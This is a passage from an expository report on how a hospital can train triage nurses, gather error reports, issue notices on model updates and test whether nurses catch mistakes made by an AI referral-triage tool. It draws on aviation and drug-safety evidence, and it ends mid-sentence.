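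*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a short workshop that changed how middle-school pupils used a language model. Pupils who took it asked more follow-up questions and were less willing to accept prompts that left out necessary information. But on one overall measure of how well they distinguished good prompts from poor ones, their lead over the control group was too small to be meaningful. They may have become more cautious in general as well as more discerning, and a school science task is quite different from work in a claims office.

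In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. After consulting it, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups reported a stronger influence from the chatbot than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, but they did not seem able to tell whether that influence had helped or hurt. The study had no comparison group, so the lecture's effect is unknown. But the result suggests that trainees cannot learn much from practice cases unless somebody tells them the right answers.

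### A training procedure for the triage nurses

The hospital could build its training as follows:

1. Choose failures from the record: errors that specialists found when they re-read letters, and corrections that nurses have reported. Include every function of the tool and, within each, the failures that do the most harm.
2. Mix them with correct proposals.
3. Have each nurse decide on every letter alone, before any discussion.
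4. Give the right answer soon afterwards and show where in the letter the evidence was.
5. Hold another session with errors at close to their real rate and at working speed.
6. Repeat the training, with new examples, when an update changes how the tool fails.

Recommendations and the Berlin experiments both support several parts of this procedure. For example, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations. It cites no trial of such a programme among nurses or doctors, and the procedure as a whole remains untested.

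The hardest choice is what share of the practice proposals should be wrong. If it is 3%, a nurse would need to check about 167 letters to meet five errors, which would take over five hours at two minutes each. But if it is a quarter, she may think the tool is much worse than it is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found some in which trust collapsed after people saw an AI system fail, even though it was performing as well as expected.

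Using both error rates makes sense. In the first session, each nurse could read 20 letters, five of them with a wrong proposal, and the trainer would tell the nurses that she had deliberately included many errors. Reading would take 40 minutes and going over the answers another 20. A week later, each nurse would read 30 letters with perhaps one or two errors, without being told how many. At two hours per nurse, the two sessions would take 80 working hours for 40 nurses, or ten eight-hour shifts.

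The trainer has to score right proposals as well as wrong ones, because a nurse who rejects all 20 proposals in the first session catches every error without learning to tell the two apart. Even a good score can mislead, because errors are rarer in real use than in training. Suppose a nurse catches four of the five errors and wrongly overrules one of the 15 right proposals. At the real error rate, 1,000 proposals contain 30 errors and 970 right answers, so at the same rates she would correct 24 errors and introduce about 65 new ones. To correct more errors than she introduces, she can wrongly overrule no more than about one right proposal in 40. This count treats all mistakes alike, and the hospital may accept some needless "urgent" classes to avoid a dangerous "routine" one. Still, praising her only for the four errors she caught would encourage her to overrule too often.

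Fifteen letters per nurse are too few to measure a rate of one in 40, but 40 nurses together judge 600 right proposals in the first session. The trainer should look for right proposals that several nurses overruled. Often those nurses will all have misunderstood the same rule. Occasionally the specialists' answer will be wrong, or the nurses will have noticed a problem in the letter that nobody had considered. The trainer then learns from the nurses too, and may discover a hazard missing from the operator sheet.

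After an update, the old examples can mislead staff. If version 2.4 of the tool handles postscripts correctly but misreads tables of test results, nurses who trained on version 2.3 will be checking the wrong part of the letter. Ten new examples in a team meeting might correct this, if the hospital has run old letters through the new version to find them. Even if the tool doesn't change, skills fade over time. *Cognitive Readiness* (Kluge, 2016), a talk on preparing control-room staff for non-routine situations, includes refresher training as a separate part of the programme. The Berlin experiments give no basis for choosing an interval between refreshers, so the hospital might start with six months and shorten it if nurses begin to miss more errors.

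### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A trainer can't build an exercise around a failure that nobody has discovered. In the Berlin results, practice helped only with the function that had failed, but this does not show that people must practise every individual error. Someone who has seen several wrong urgency classes may well check the next one more carefully, whatever caused the error. This is more likely if the trainer, when giving the answers, keeps returning to the general check of whether the class fits the symptoms in the letter.

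The hospital can test this easily by leaving one known kind of failure, such as misread dates, out of the first session and including it in the second. If nurses catch it about as often as the failures they have practised, the training has probably taught them to spot unfamiliar failures too. If they miss it, they have learned to recognise only the specific failures they were shown.

For letters where a mistake would be serious, nurses can also choose a class before they see the tool's proposal. The sepsis article recommends this kind of independent assessment. Nurses don't need to know how the tool fails to do this, so it could work against unknown failures as well as known ones. But it takes as long as working without the tool, so the hospital could not do it for all 2,000 letters a day.

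Operators also need to know their own work well. Bainbridge (1983), a paper on industrial automation, argued that people use their knowledge of a process to work out how to handle unusual situations. The nurses therefore need to know about illnesses and referrals much more than about neural networks, and they maintain that knowledge by triaging some letters without the tool. In the first experiment Manzey and colleagues describe, students with less automated aids got better at controlling the system by hand, but students whose aid carried out the repairs for them did not. Supervisors of AI agents are in much the same position as this second group, so they might complete a few cases themselves each week.

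Operators should practise what to do when they don't know the cause of a failure, which is to set the tool's proposal aside, decide from the letter, tell the person who collects reports, and ask whether colleagues have seen the same thing. An agent's supervisor has to practise stopping it and finding out what it has already changed. Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator who takes over from a machine needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, because something has probably gone wrong. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who will take a nurse's remaining letters when she stops to investigate one.

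## Collecting operators' reports and announcing changes

A nurse who has rejected an AI system's wrong proposal still has to report it to someone who can act on the report. In 2026, inspectors found that one of the largest incident systems in American health care had not recorded AI errors, although many employers assume that their existing incident systems will.

### 180,000 reports a year and no mention of AI

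The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes and summarising care. VA staff file about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched those reports for mentions of AI and found none.

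The chatbots very likely made some mistakes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented content, and 44% of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

A more likely explanation is that the reporting form had no place for such mistakes, because its list of causes did not include AI. VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added, but VA shares the system with the Defense Department, and nobody had made a formal decision. The safety manager who enters a report may also classify it by what happened to the patient and leave out the chatbot. VA cannot go back and check the records either, because nothing marks which ones a chatbot helped to write.

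The clinicians, who were the operators, could discuss one of the chatbots and give feedback on it in an online forum, where 10,997 active users wrote 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. But the officials in charge of AI had not coordinated with the patient safety centre when they introduced the tools, so the safety staff were uninformed and nobody could find a pattern and warn the operators about it. In an earlier memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the inspectors had pointed out that VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

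The inspectors interviewed leaders but not clinicians, so it is unclear how many clinicians had noticed errors or tried to report them. VA has agreed to track AI in its safety reports and to train staff to report events involving AI, and aims to do both by April 2027. An employer that controls its own reporting form could add a box for AI within a day. The Institute for Work & Health recommends searching ordinary incident reports for signs that an AI system contributed, but this works only if the reports mention the system.

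### Why staff stay silent

Adding a box won't help if people are afraid to tick it. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies of why health care staff do or don't report incidents. The studies mentioned barriers 748 times. The most common barrier was fear of the consequences, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process, with 110. The most common complaint about the process was the time it takes to fill in the form. These figures show how often researchers came across a barrier, not how many reports it prevented.

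Staff often have good reason to fear reporting. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, describes mental health staff who believed incident reports were mainly used to decide whom to blame. It also describes ambulance services where staff had come to feel supported when they reported, so this fear can be reduced. In a survey of 251 Iranian nurses, summarised in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 49% had experienced an error and 71% had not reported it. Their reasons included blame, financial penalties and a lack of feedback.

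A lack of feedback discourages staff from reporting about as much as a bad form does, and both are much easier to fix than fear. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% of staff said that the lack of feedback put them off reporting, and 30.3% blamed long, complex forms.

In *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues (2015) found similar barriers in 30 studies, along with uncertainty about what to report. In one of those studies, a controlled trial in Australian hospitals by Evans and colleagues (2007), ten units received training, a choice of ways to report and more feedback, while ten others carried on as before. Reporting rose more in the first group, though the trial cannot show which part of the package was responsible.

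With AI, staff may also be unsure whether an error was theirs or the machine's. The evidence for this is indirect. Polisena and colleagues cite a British audit in which 1,021 of 12,084 safety incidents were due to medical devices. The device had failed in 43.8% of those, and staff had used it inappropriately in 29.3%. An AI error is often both the tool's and the operator's, as when the tool proposed "routine" and the nurse accepted it. If she has to decide whose fault it was before she can report it, she may well blame herself and not report it.

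### How aviation gets people to report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington at night descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew approaching the same airport made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

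The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in response. NASA's *ASRS* explains that the FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. The FAA realised that pilots would not trust a system run by the FAA, which can punish them. NASA has no such power.

Reporting also brings pilots a benefit. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their certificates for an inadvertent violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and have had no violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

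1. Two experienced analysts read each report within five working days.
2. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
4. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original.
5. NASA publishes instructive reports in a monthly newsletter.

People in aviation sent in 106,087 reports in 2023. Some led to small, quick repairs. Los Angeles airport, for example, promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could misread in bad weather.

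These accounts come from the organisation that runs the reporting system, and they don't include a controlled test of whether the system prevents accidents. NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. A hospital therefore can't calculate the triage tool's error rate from nurses' reports.

A hospital can copy parts of this. It can give the job of collecting reports to somebody with no say over the nurses' appraisals or shifts. It can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly, and list the exceptions, such as deliberate harm. It cannot make that promise on behalf of a court or the nursing regulator, and should say so. The collector can remove names before passing a report on, but in a team of 40, a letter number and a time of day may be enough to identify the nurse. The specialists usually need only the text of the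 letter, so the collector can usually leave those details out too.

Full independence is harder to copy. An airline that runs its own reporting scheme can tailor remedies to its needs, but NASA points out that staff may hold back and the company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing findings. The lessons may also not reach other airlines, as happened in 1974. The hospital should therefore send anonymised reports to the developer and to other hospitals that use the tool.

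It should check whether anyone acts on its alerts. According to Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, NASA does not do this because it wants to remain neutral, but nurses would reasonably expect their own employer to check. Connell also describes how VA agreed with NASA in 2000 to build a medical version of the system, so VA has known about this model for a quarter of a century.

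### A working exchange for the triage tool

At the invented hospital, Helen Marsh collects the reports, and her number is on the operator sheet. The time limits below are suggestions that no trial has tested. NASA's five working days would be too slow here, because the tool can repeat an error several times a day.

| Step | Who owns it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nurses what they have noticed | Team leader on each shift | Ten minutes every week |
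| Report a wrong or odd proposal | The nurse who saw it | By the end of the shift, in under two minutes |
| Sort the report by severity | Helen, or a named deputy when she is away | Within an hour if a patient may be at risk, otherwise the same working day |
| Answer the reporter | Helen | Within two working days |
| Test the suspected pattern and decide what to do | Specialists and the head of triage | Within a week; the head of triage can restrict the tool at once |
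| Change the operator sheet or the system | Helen for the sheet, IT or the developer for the system | The next working day for the sheet, an agreed date for the system |
| Tell all shifts | Team leaders | Before each shift's next letter if urgent, otherwise within two working days |

The weekly briefing starts with what happened to last week's reports. The team leader then asks questions that cannot be answered with "no", such as "Which proposal surprised you most this week?" or "What do you check now that you didn't check a month ago?" Nurses write down their answers before anyone speaks. The briefing takes a combined total of just under seven working hours a week for 40 nurses.

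The software should fill in most of the report form: the letter number, the tool's version, the time and the proposed class. The nurse adds the class she chose and one line on what looked wrong, and ticks a box if a patient may already have waited too long. She can also tick "not sure this is an error". The form has no field for the cause or for who made the mistake. If nurses report a fifth of the 60 daily errors, they spend a total of 24 minutes a day on reports.

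Other operators need small changes to this form. For a supervisor of AI agents, the button should save the agent's log, because she may not be able to reconstruct later what the agent did. A claims handler needs a quota that allows time for reporting, or each report will put him behind on his claims.

Helen sorts reports by how bad the harm could be, so a nurse's odd theory about cancer referrals goes ahead of a well-documented complaint about a misspelt name. She then writes back, even if she has no explanation yet:

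> Thank you. We ran your letter again and got the same wrong class. Two colleagues have sent in similar letters. The specialists are testing the pattern, and I will tell you what they find by Friday.

A reply like this takes a minute or two to write, so 12 a day take less than half an hour. If the specialists find nothing, Helen should still tell the nurse and explain what they tried.

### Urgent notices, and what drug warnings teach about them

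Some reports can't wait for the weekly briefing. Helen needs authority to send an urgent notice without asking a committee, for example:

> From 2 pm today, do not accept "routine" for letters from the Northgate practice. Read them in full and choose the class yourself. The tool has marked three urgent letters from Northgate as routine since this morning. We do not know why, or whether it affects other practices. Helen Marsh (4410) will write again by noon tomorrow.

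The notice should appear on every screen before the next letter opens, and team leaders should read it out at each handover and confirm to Helen that they have done so. The promise to write again by noon matters because temporary instructions tend to stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply.

The best evidence on how professionals respond to one-off notices comes from drug safety warnings, and it is mixed. *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* notes three systematic reviews, which include many studies that contradict one another. One review, by Dusetzina and colleagues (2012), covered 49 studies of American warnings about 16 drugs or groups of drugs. When regulators advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, but monitoring increased only a little and not for long. Warnings about one group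 of patients also often affected prescribing for others. By analogy, a notice telling nurses to check letters with postscripts might make them distrust the tool in general without getting them to check many more postscripts.

Many notices never reach the people they are meant for. *Enhancing medication risk communication in developing countries* (Panickar, Aziz and Kamarulzaman, 2022) reports a survey of 1,146 Malaysian doctors and pharmacists in which only 20.7% were aware of the safety letters that drug companies send directly to health professionals. Yet of the four kinds of notice in the survey, respondents most often reported acting on these letters. The sample was not random, and people may overstate how often they follow advice.

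The form of a notice probably matters too. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) compared two British warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. The 2004 warning was an urgent message with simple advice, while the 2009 warning appeared in a routine bulletin with more complicated advice. Prescribing fell after both, but more abruptly after the first. Other things changed in those five years, so the wording and delivery may not explain the whole difference.

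A warning can also deter people from using something that would help them. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* warnings reports that use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell by 38.0% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, after the regulator warned of possible psychiatric side effects. The regulator removed its most prominent warning in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in those side effects. Some smokers may have missed a treatment that would have helped them, although the study was observational and cannot establish how many. Early notices about poorly understood hazards will sometimes be wrong, and the issuer has to withdraw them as visibly as it sent them.

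A notice also needs to name who should take the action it requests. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, an Irish survey, suggests putting the advice into the patient's electronic record and making clear which professional should act on it. If the Northgate notice went to both nurses and specialists without assigning the letters to either, each group might leave them to the other.

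### Why every model update needs its own notice

An update that makes a tool more accurate can also make it less safe to use. Version 2.3 makes about 3.6 errors a day on those letters. Nurses who know about the postscripts might catch nine in ten, so roughly one error gets through every three days. Suppose version 2.4 fixes the postscript problem but makes three errors a day on tables of test results, and the nurses catch only a third because nobody has told them about the change. Two errors a day now get through, even though the tool makes fewer of these errors than before.

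The developer might announce version 2.4 only as "improved handling of long letters". After running old letters through the new version, the hospital could write:

| Triage tool: what changes on Monday | |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2.4 replaces 2.3 at 7 am on 12 October 2026. The number is at the bottom of your screen. |
| Fixed | Symptoms in a PS. The tool got 1 of 60 test letters wrong, down from 54. |
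| New failure | Tables of test results. It got 12 of 40 test letters wrong. |
| Not fixed | It can still misread handwritten dates, and it still sees only the letter. |
| Not known | Whether it still gets about 3 of every 100 letters wrong overall. We are checking a new sample. |
| Start doing | Read any table of results yourself before you accept "routine". |
| Keep doing | Read the reason for referral and the last lines. Sixty letters is a small test. |
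| If something looks odd | Report it, even if it seems minor. For urgent problems, ring Helen Marsh on 4410. Sheet 5 replaces sheet 4. |

If later checks confirm that the postscripts are fixed, the hospital can drop that check. If checks are never dropped, tasks accumulate with each update until nurses start choosing for themselves which ones to skip.

An update that appears to change nothing is still worth a one-line notice. Nurses following the operator sheet will ring Helen if the version number on their screen doesn't match, so without a notice she could get 40 calls on the same morning.

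The hospital can write such a notice only if it learns of the update in time. It can require advance notice in the contract, but developers sometimes change a model without changing its version number. To detect such changes, IT could run the same 200 old letters through the tool every night. If a change alters the proposal for 2% of letters, the chance that at least one of the 200 will get a different proposal is 98% (1 − 0.98^200). The tool once gave the same letter two different classes, so Helen also needs to know how much the results vary from night to night without an update before she treats a difference as a sign of one.

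### Signs that the exchange is failing

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | Nurses don't notice the errors, fear blame or see no point in reporting | How many errors the specialists found in the same week |
| The same report again and again | The warning never arrived, or the remedy doesn't work | Whether the latest reporter had seen the current sheet |
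| Long delays | Reports are waiting for one person or for the developer | The date on which each step was finished |
| Reports only from new staff | Experienced nurses have stopped checking or given up on reporting | What happened to the last report each of them made |

A week without error reports is much stronger evidence that nurses rarely report errors than that the tool is working well, though a manager may take it as good news. The tool makes about 300 errors in a five-day week. Even if nurses independently reported only one error in 100, the chance of a week without a single report would be about 5% (0.99^300).

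The person who reads the reports should keep counting repeated ones, even if they are tiresome and she is tempted to close them as duplicates. A known failure that nurses suddenly report twice as often may have become more common. If the reporters had all read the sheet, the warning has reached them, so the hospital should look again at the remedy.

When only new staff report, it may be because they are the only people still reading the letters closely, though the hospital might conclude that they are making a fuss. An experienced nurse may have reported the same thing a year ago and heard nothing. If so, Helen could start by finding and answering that report.

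## Testing whether the communication worked

When a manager asks whether the operator sheet worked, she could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Outcome | What it means for the triage nurses | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The current sheet reached every nurse | Delivery records; asking each nurse what changed in the latest edition |
| Understood | They can say what may go wrong and what to do | Open questions, teach-back, prediction tests |
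| Acted on | They make the checks with 30 letters waiting | Observation, logs, seeded errors |
| Fewer errors get through | Fewer patients end up in the wrong class | Specialists re-reading a sample of finished letters |

A sheet can succeed on the first three rows and fail on the fourth. For example, every nurse might read the postscripts while most errors come from something else.

Many employers have only attendance records and satisfaction scores, which show whether staff came to a session and liked it, but not whether they understood the hazards. In *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, hospital cleaners understood most of the hazard signs poorly, even though about 90% had received special training on detergents and 81% had a positive attitude to safety. Cleaners with better attitudes tended to know more signs, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.31).

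*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), a review of studies with patients, describes a trial in an American emergency department in which one way of giving instructions improved patients' understanding of their medicines and follow-up care but not their satisfaction. Listeners' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether they understood, and so is the speaker's own impression. In a study the review cites, 77% of doctors believed that their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

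### Asking what the message means

A simple test for safety symbols also suits an operator sheet. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of American safety symbols, has people write down what each symbol means and what they should do about it. For a picture of a hand caught in machinery, a good answer is that moving gears could injure you and you should keep your hands away. "Gears and hand" and "be careful" are poor answers. By the same standard, a nurse who writes "be careful with the tool" has not shown that she understood the sheet.

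The protocol cites the draft American standard's pass mark of at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions", which are misreadings that could lead somebody into danger. Testers count these separately because they are worse than not knowing. A report on workplace symbols from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, warns that a symbol can be dangerous if people take it to mean the opposite of its intended meaning. The international standard, ISO 3864, requires only 67% correct answers.

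For 40 nurses, the American pass mark requires at least 34 right answers and no more than two dangerous misreadings. A sheet with 36 right answers would still fail if three of the other four nurses thought a filled box meant the tool was sure. The pass marks are conventions, so even if the sheet passes, a hospital should talk to any nurse who misreads the box this way.

The questions should be open-ended. According to In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication, the 2022 revision of the American standard dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated. A list of answers gives clues, and it can reveal only the misunderstandings that the tester has already thought of. Even with a list to choose from, at least 85% of the factory workers in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* understood only five of 22 signs. For the sign that warns of a low obstacle overhead, 35% chose the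 right meaning and 39% chose "falling object hazard", a mistake that may keep a worker from ducking.

The hospital should also include new starters in the test, since a senior nurse may get the right answer from experience rather than from the sheet. *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* tested its pictures on nursing students and excluded working nurses, whose experience would have made the pictures easier to understand.

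### Teach-back

In teach-back, the listener explains the message in their own words. The speaker corrects any mistakes and asks again until the explanation is right. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends starting with a sentence that puts the focus on the communication, so that the listener doesn't feel tested. Helen Marsh might say, "I want to check that I explained this properly. What would you tell a new colleague about blank boxes?"

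Talevski's group found benefits from teach-back in 19 of 20 studies, but rated only four as high quality. In one study, patients leaving an emergency department recalled 82.1% of their instructions after teach-back and 70.0% without it. In another, 86% of people with lung disease could use their inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them could after a second. But the advantage can fade. People with diabetes who had teach-back remembered more immediately after a lesson than people who had only the lesson, but not two weeks later.

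Stricter reviews reach more cautious conclusions. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covered nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It found moderate-certainty evidence that programmes with teach-back help parents give the right dose of medicine, and low-certainty evidence that parents know more about the medicine. Most of the programmes also used pictures, plain language or a dosing syringe, which may explain much of the benefit. In one trial that isolated teach-back, all 85 caregivers saw pictures showing how much toothpaste a small child needs, and about half of them also had teach-back. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to the right amount, though the pictures alone may have been enough for such a simple task.

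*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, found that teach-back improved knowledge and self-care more consistently than it reduced hospital readmissions, so better understanding did not reliably lead to better results. All this evidence comes from patients and parents, and the person explaining always knew the right answer.

Teach-back still seems worth using with operators because, at three minutes per nurse, it takes only two hours for all 40. For a poorly understood hazard, Helen should also ask what the hospital does *not* know about the tool. A nurse who answers "Nothing, it's the postscripts" has missed the most important line on the sheet.

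### Predicting what a change would do

A nurse may be able to explain the sheet and still not know what to do when something changes. Barrett and colleagues propose a harder test for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. An expert prepares six changes, such as an unvalidated model update or half as many people to review the system's work, and keeps them secret until the test. The decision-maker writes down how each change would affect the hazards, and passes if at least five predictions are correct or well reasoned. Any confident mistake goes into the decision-maker's register of gaps.

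Barrett's group also suggests having the decision-maker explain the system to a colleague from another department without notes and then answer questions for 15 minutes. "The case says so" is not an acceptable answer. The group wrote these tests for a fictional robotics company and had not yet tried them, so nobody knows how well they work.

A version for the triage nurses could fit on six cards and take about ten minutes.

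| Change | A good answer |
|---|---|
| The screen shows a new version number | Old failures may have gone and new ones may have appeared. Ring Helen before relying on the sheet. |
| A practice starts using a form that ends with "Other concerns" | The tool might miss symptoms there, as it does in a PS. Nobody has tested this, so read that part. |
| Patients' records now open beside the letter | I can see more, but the tool still reads only the letter. |
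| An outbreak doubles the number of urgent letters | More of the letters marked "routine" will really be urgent, even if the tool is no worse. |
| A ward sends in discharge summaries | Nobody has tested the tool on these, so don't use it for them. |
| The hospital buys a better scanner | There should be fewer blank boxes. A filled box still doesn't mean that the tool is sure. |

If these were yes-or-no questions, a nurse who guessed every answer would get at least five right about one time in nine. Open answers prevent this, but someone has to mark them. No one yet knows the answer to the "Other concerns" card, so the marker should give credit for sensible reasoning. The hospital can then find the answer by running some altered letters through its test copy of the tool. If most of the nurses get the same card wrong, the sheet probably needs rewriting.

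### Seeded errors

Nurses taking a test know they are being tested and have no queue of work waiting. To test operators during ordinary work instead, somebody can insert a wrong output, called a seeded error, and see whether they catch it.

Airports have used the idea for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that security staff miss more threats when threats are rare. The fake ones make threats more common and give staff feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Staff typically catch 80 to 90% of the fake threats. At many airports, EU rules require anyone who scores too low to retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

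The fakes have to look real, because someone who has learned to spot fakes can get a high score without being good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. About 34% were unrealistic in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 8% when the software had added the weapon to a bag and 65% when the weapon was added to loose items in a tray.

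Hospitals have a further problem, because a nurse might miss the seeded error and harm a patient. The triage office could insert them like this:

1. Take an old letter that the tool really misclassified, from a patient whose treatment is over. Change the name, dates and other identifying details, and have two specialists agree on the right class.
2. Give the letter a patient number that the booking system rejects. Try this with a dummy letter first.
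3. As soon as the nurse chooses a class, tell her that the letter was a test and show her the right answer.
4. At the end of each shift, have a named person check that no test letters are left in the queue, and keep them out of the error reports.
5. Stop the tests when the office is short-staffed or an urgent notice is in force.

Nobody should change the proposal on a live letter, even if a colleague promises to correct it later. For a supervisor of AI agents, the test could use a wrong action waiting for approval in a copy of the system that isn't connected to real records. For a claims handler, it could use a claim number that the payment system rejects.

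Staff should know beforehand that some letters will be tests, but not which ones. They should also know why the tests exist, roughly how often to expect one, who will see the results and what happens if they miss one. They need a firm rule to treat every letter as real, or somebody will eventually dismiss a strange but genuine letter as a test. Individual results should probably go only to the nurse herself, and managers should see figures for the whole team. If she could lose shifts over a low score, she has a reason to look for test letters instead of errors. Secret testing would be worse, since nurses who discover it may stop reporting mistakes.

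With one test letter per nurse per day, the hospital gets 800 results in 20 working days, and reading the letters takes 80 minutes a day across the office. That is enough to judge a warning, but 20 results per nurse are too few to judge individuals. A nurse who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily score anywhere from 8 to 16 out of 20. The tests also raise the number of wrong proposals each nurse sees from 1.5 to 2.5 a day, which may make her more alert, so she may do worse once they stop.

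Measuring the errors that get through is slower. If nurses catch 60% of the 30 errors in 1,000 proposals, 12 get through, and if they catch 80%, six do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, specialists would need to re-read about 3,900 letters from before the warning and another 3,900 from after it. Each batch would take about 130 hours. The hospital should keep re-reading letters because the errors that get through are the ones that affect patients, but it may not have an answer for months.

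### More suspicious or more discerning

As in training, the hospital has to count the right proposals that nurses reject as well as the errors they catch. Suppose it gives the nurses 60 old letters, 15 of them with wrong proposals, and then sends a general warning that the tool makes mistakes and everyone must stay vigilant. Later it repeats the test with 60 different letters. Before the warning, the nurses catch 60% of the wrong proposals and reject 2 of the 45 right ones. Afterwards they catch 80% and reject 7 of 45.

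The manager is pleased with the 80%. But at the tool's real error rate, the result would look like this:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 18 | 12 | 43 |
| After the warning | 24 | 6 | 151 |

The nurses catch six more errors and make about 108 more needless rejections. The tool has only two classes, so each needless rejection puts a letter in the wrong one. The number of misclassified letters rises from 55 to 157. Accepting every proposal unread would have left 30. The actual numbers would probably be lower, because people reject less when errors are rare, as the airport screeners do. If most of the new mistakes are routine letters marked "urgent", the hospital might accept them to avoid missing a few very sick patients, but it should do so knowingly.

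Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, explains what happened. In this theory, every proposal makes the nurse a little suspicious, wrong ones usually more so than right ones, and she rejects a proposal when her suspicion passes a cut-off. If a warning lowers her cut-off, she catches more errors but also rejects more right proposals. If it teaches her what an error looks like, the difference in suspicion between wrong and right proposals grows, and she can catch more errors without rejecting more right proposals.

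The index d' (pronounced "d-prime") measures how far apart they are:

d' = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A nurse who is equally likely to reject a right proposal or a wrong one has a d' of 0.

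| | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Calculation | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 4.4% (2 of 45) | 0.25 + 1.70 | 1.95 |
| After the general warning | 80% | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 0.84 + 1.01 | 1.85 |
| If they had caught more without extra rejections | 80% | 4.4% (2 of 45) | 0.84 + 1.70 | 2.54 |

With 40 nurses, chance could easily produce a drop of 0.1, so the warning probably did not make them less discerning. But they are more suspicious than before without being more discerning. The bottom row shows the result one would hope for from a specific instruction, such as to read the postscript. The hospital can use the same calculation to judge a flag on doubtful letters, or training in which nurses practise on known failures.

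Other measures can lead to a different conclusion. In their disclaimer experiment, Bo and colleagues divided the amount of right advice followed by the amount of wrong advice followed. By that ratio, the nurses would seem to have improved a lot, from 2.4 to 4.2. The index d' has a weakness too, because it assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of triage nurses. Whichever measure the hospital uses, it should also report the two rejection rates.

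### Comparing a notice with an exchange

To find out whether talking with nurses works better than sending them a notice, the hospital has to give two groups the same facts, practice letters and time, say 20 minutes. The one-way group watches a recorded talk by a specialist. The two-way group hears a shorter version from the same specialist and spends the rest of the time asking questions. If a question reveals something urgent, both groups have to hear about it the same day, even though this weakens the comparison.

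Both groups then take the same tests, which include right and wrong proposals, before the session and again after a week, three months and six months. The later tests matter because an early advantage can disappear, as it did within two weeks for the people with diabetes. The person who marks the open answers shouldn't know which group a nurse was in, and the hospital should choose its main measure before it sees any results. Şenol's group rated none of the main results in their nine trials as at low risk of bias. Common problems were missing data, possible selective reporting, and self-reported outcomes that participants could have answered differently because they knew which group they were in.

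This design tests whether asking questions helps. It can't show whether nurses' reports lead to a better notice, because everybody in the hospital would benefit from the better notice. To test that, researchers would have to compare hospitals that collect reports and revise their notices with hospitals that don't, and see which find the cause of an error sooner.

The hospital should assign whole teams at random, not individual nurses. Nurses on the same shift talk to each other, so the one-way group would soon hear the answers that the two-way group got. But this makes the results less informative. Ten nurses on one team share a team leader, a workload and each other's habits, so if they all do well, the reason may be their leader. The usual correction divides the number of people by a "design effect":

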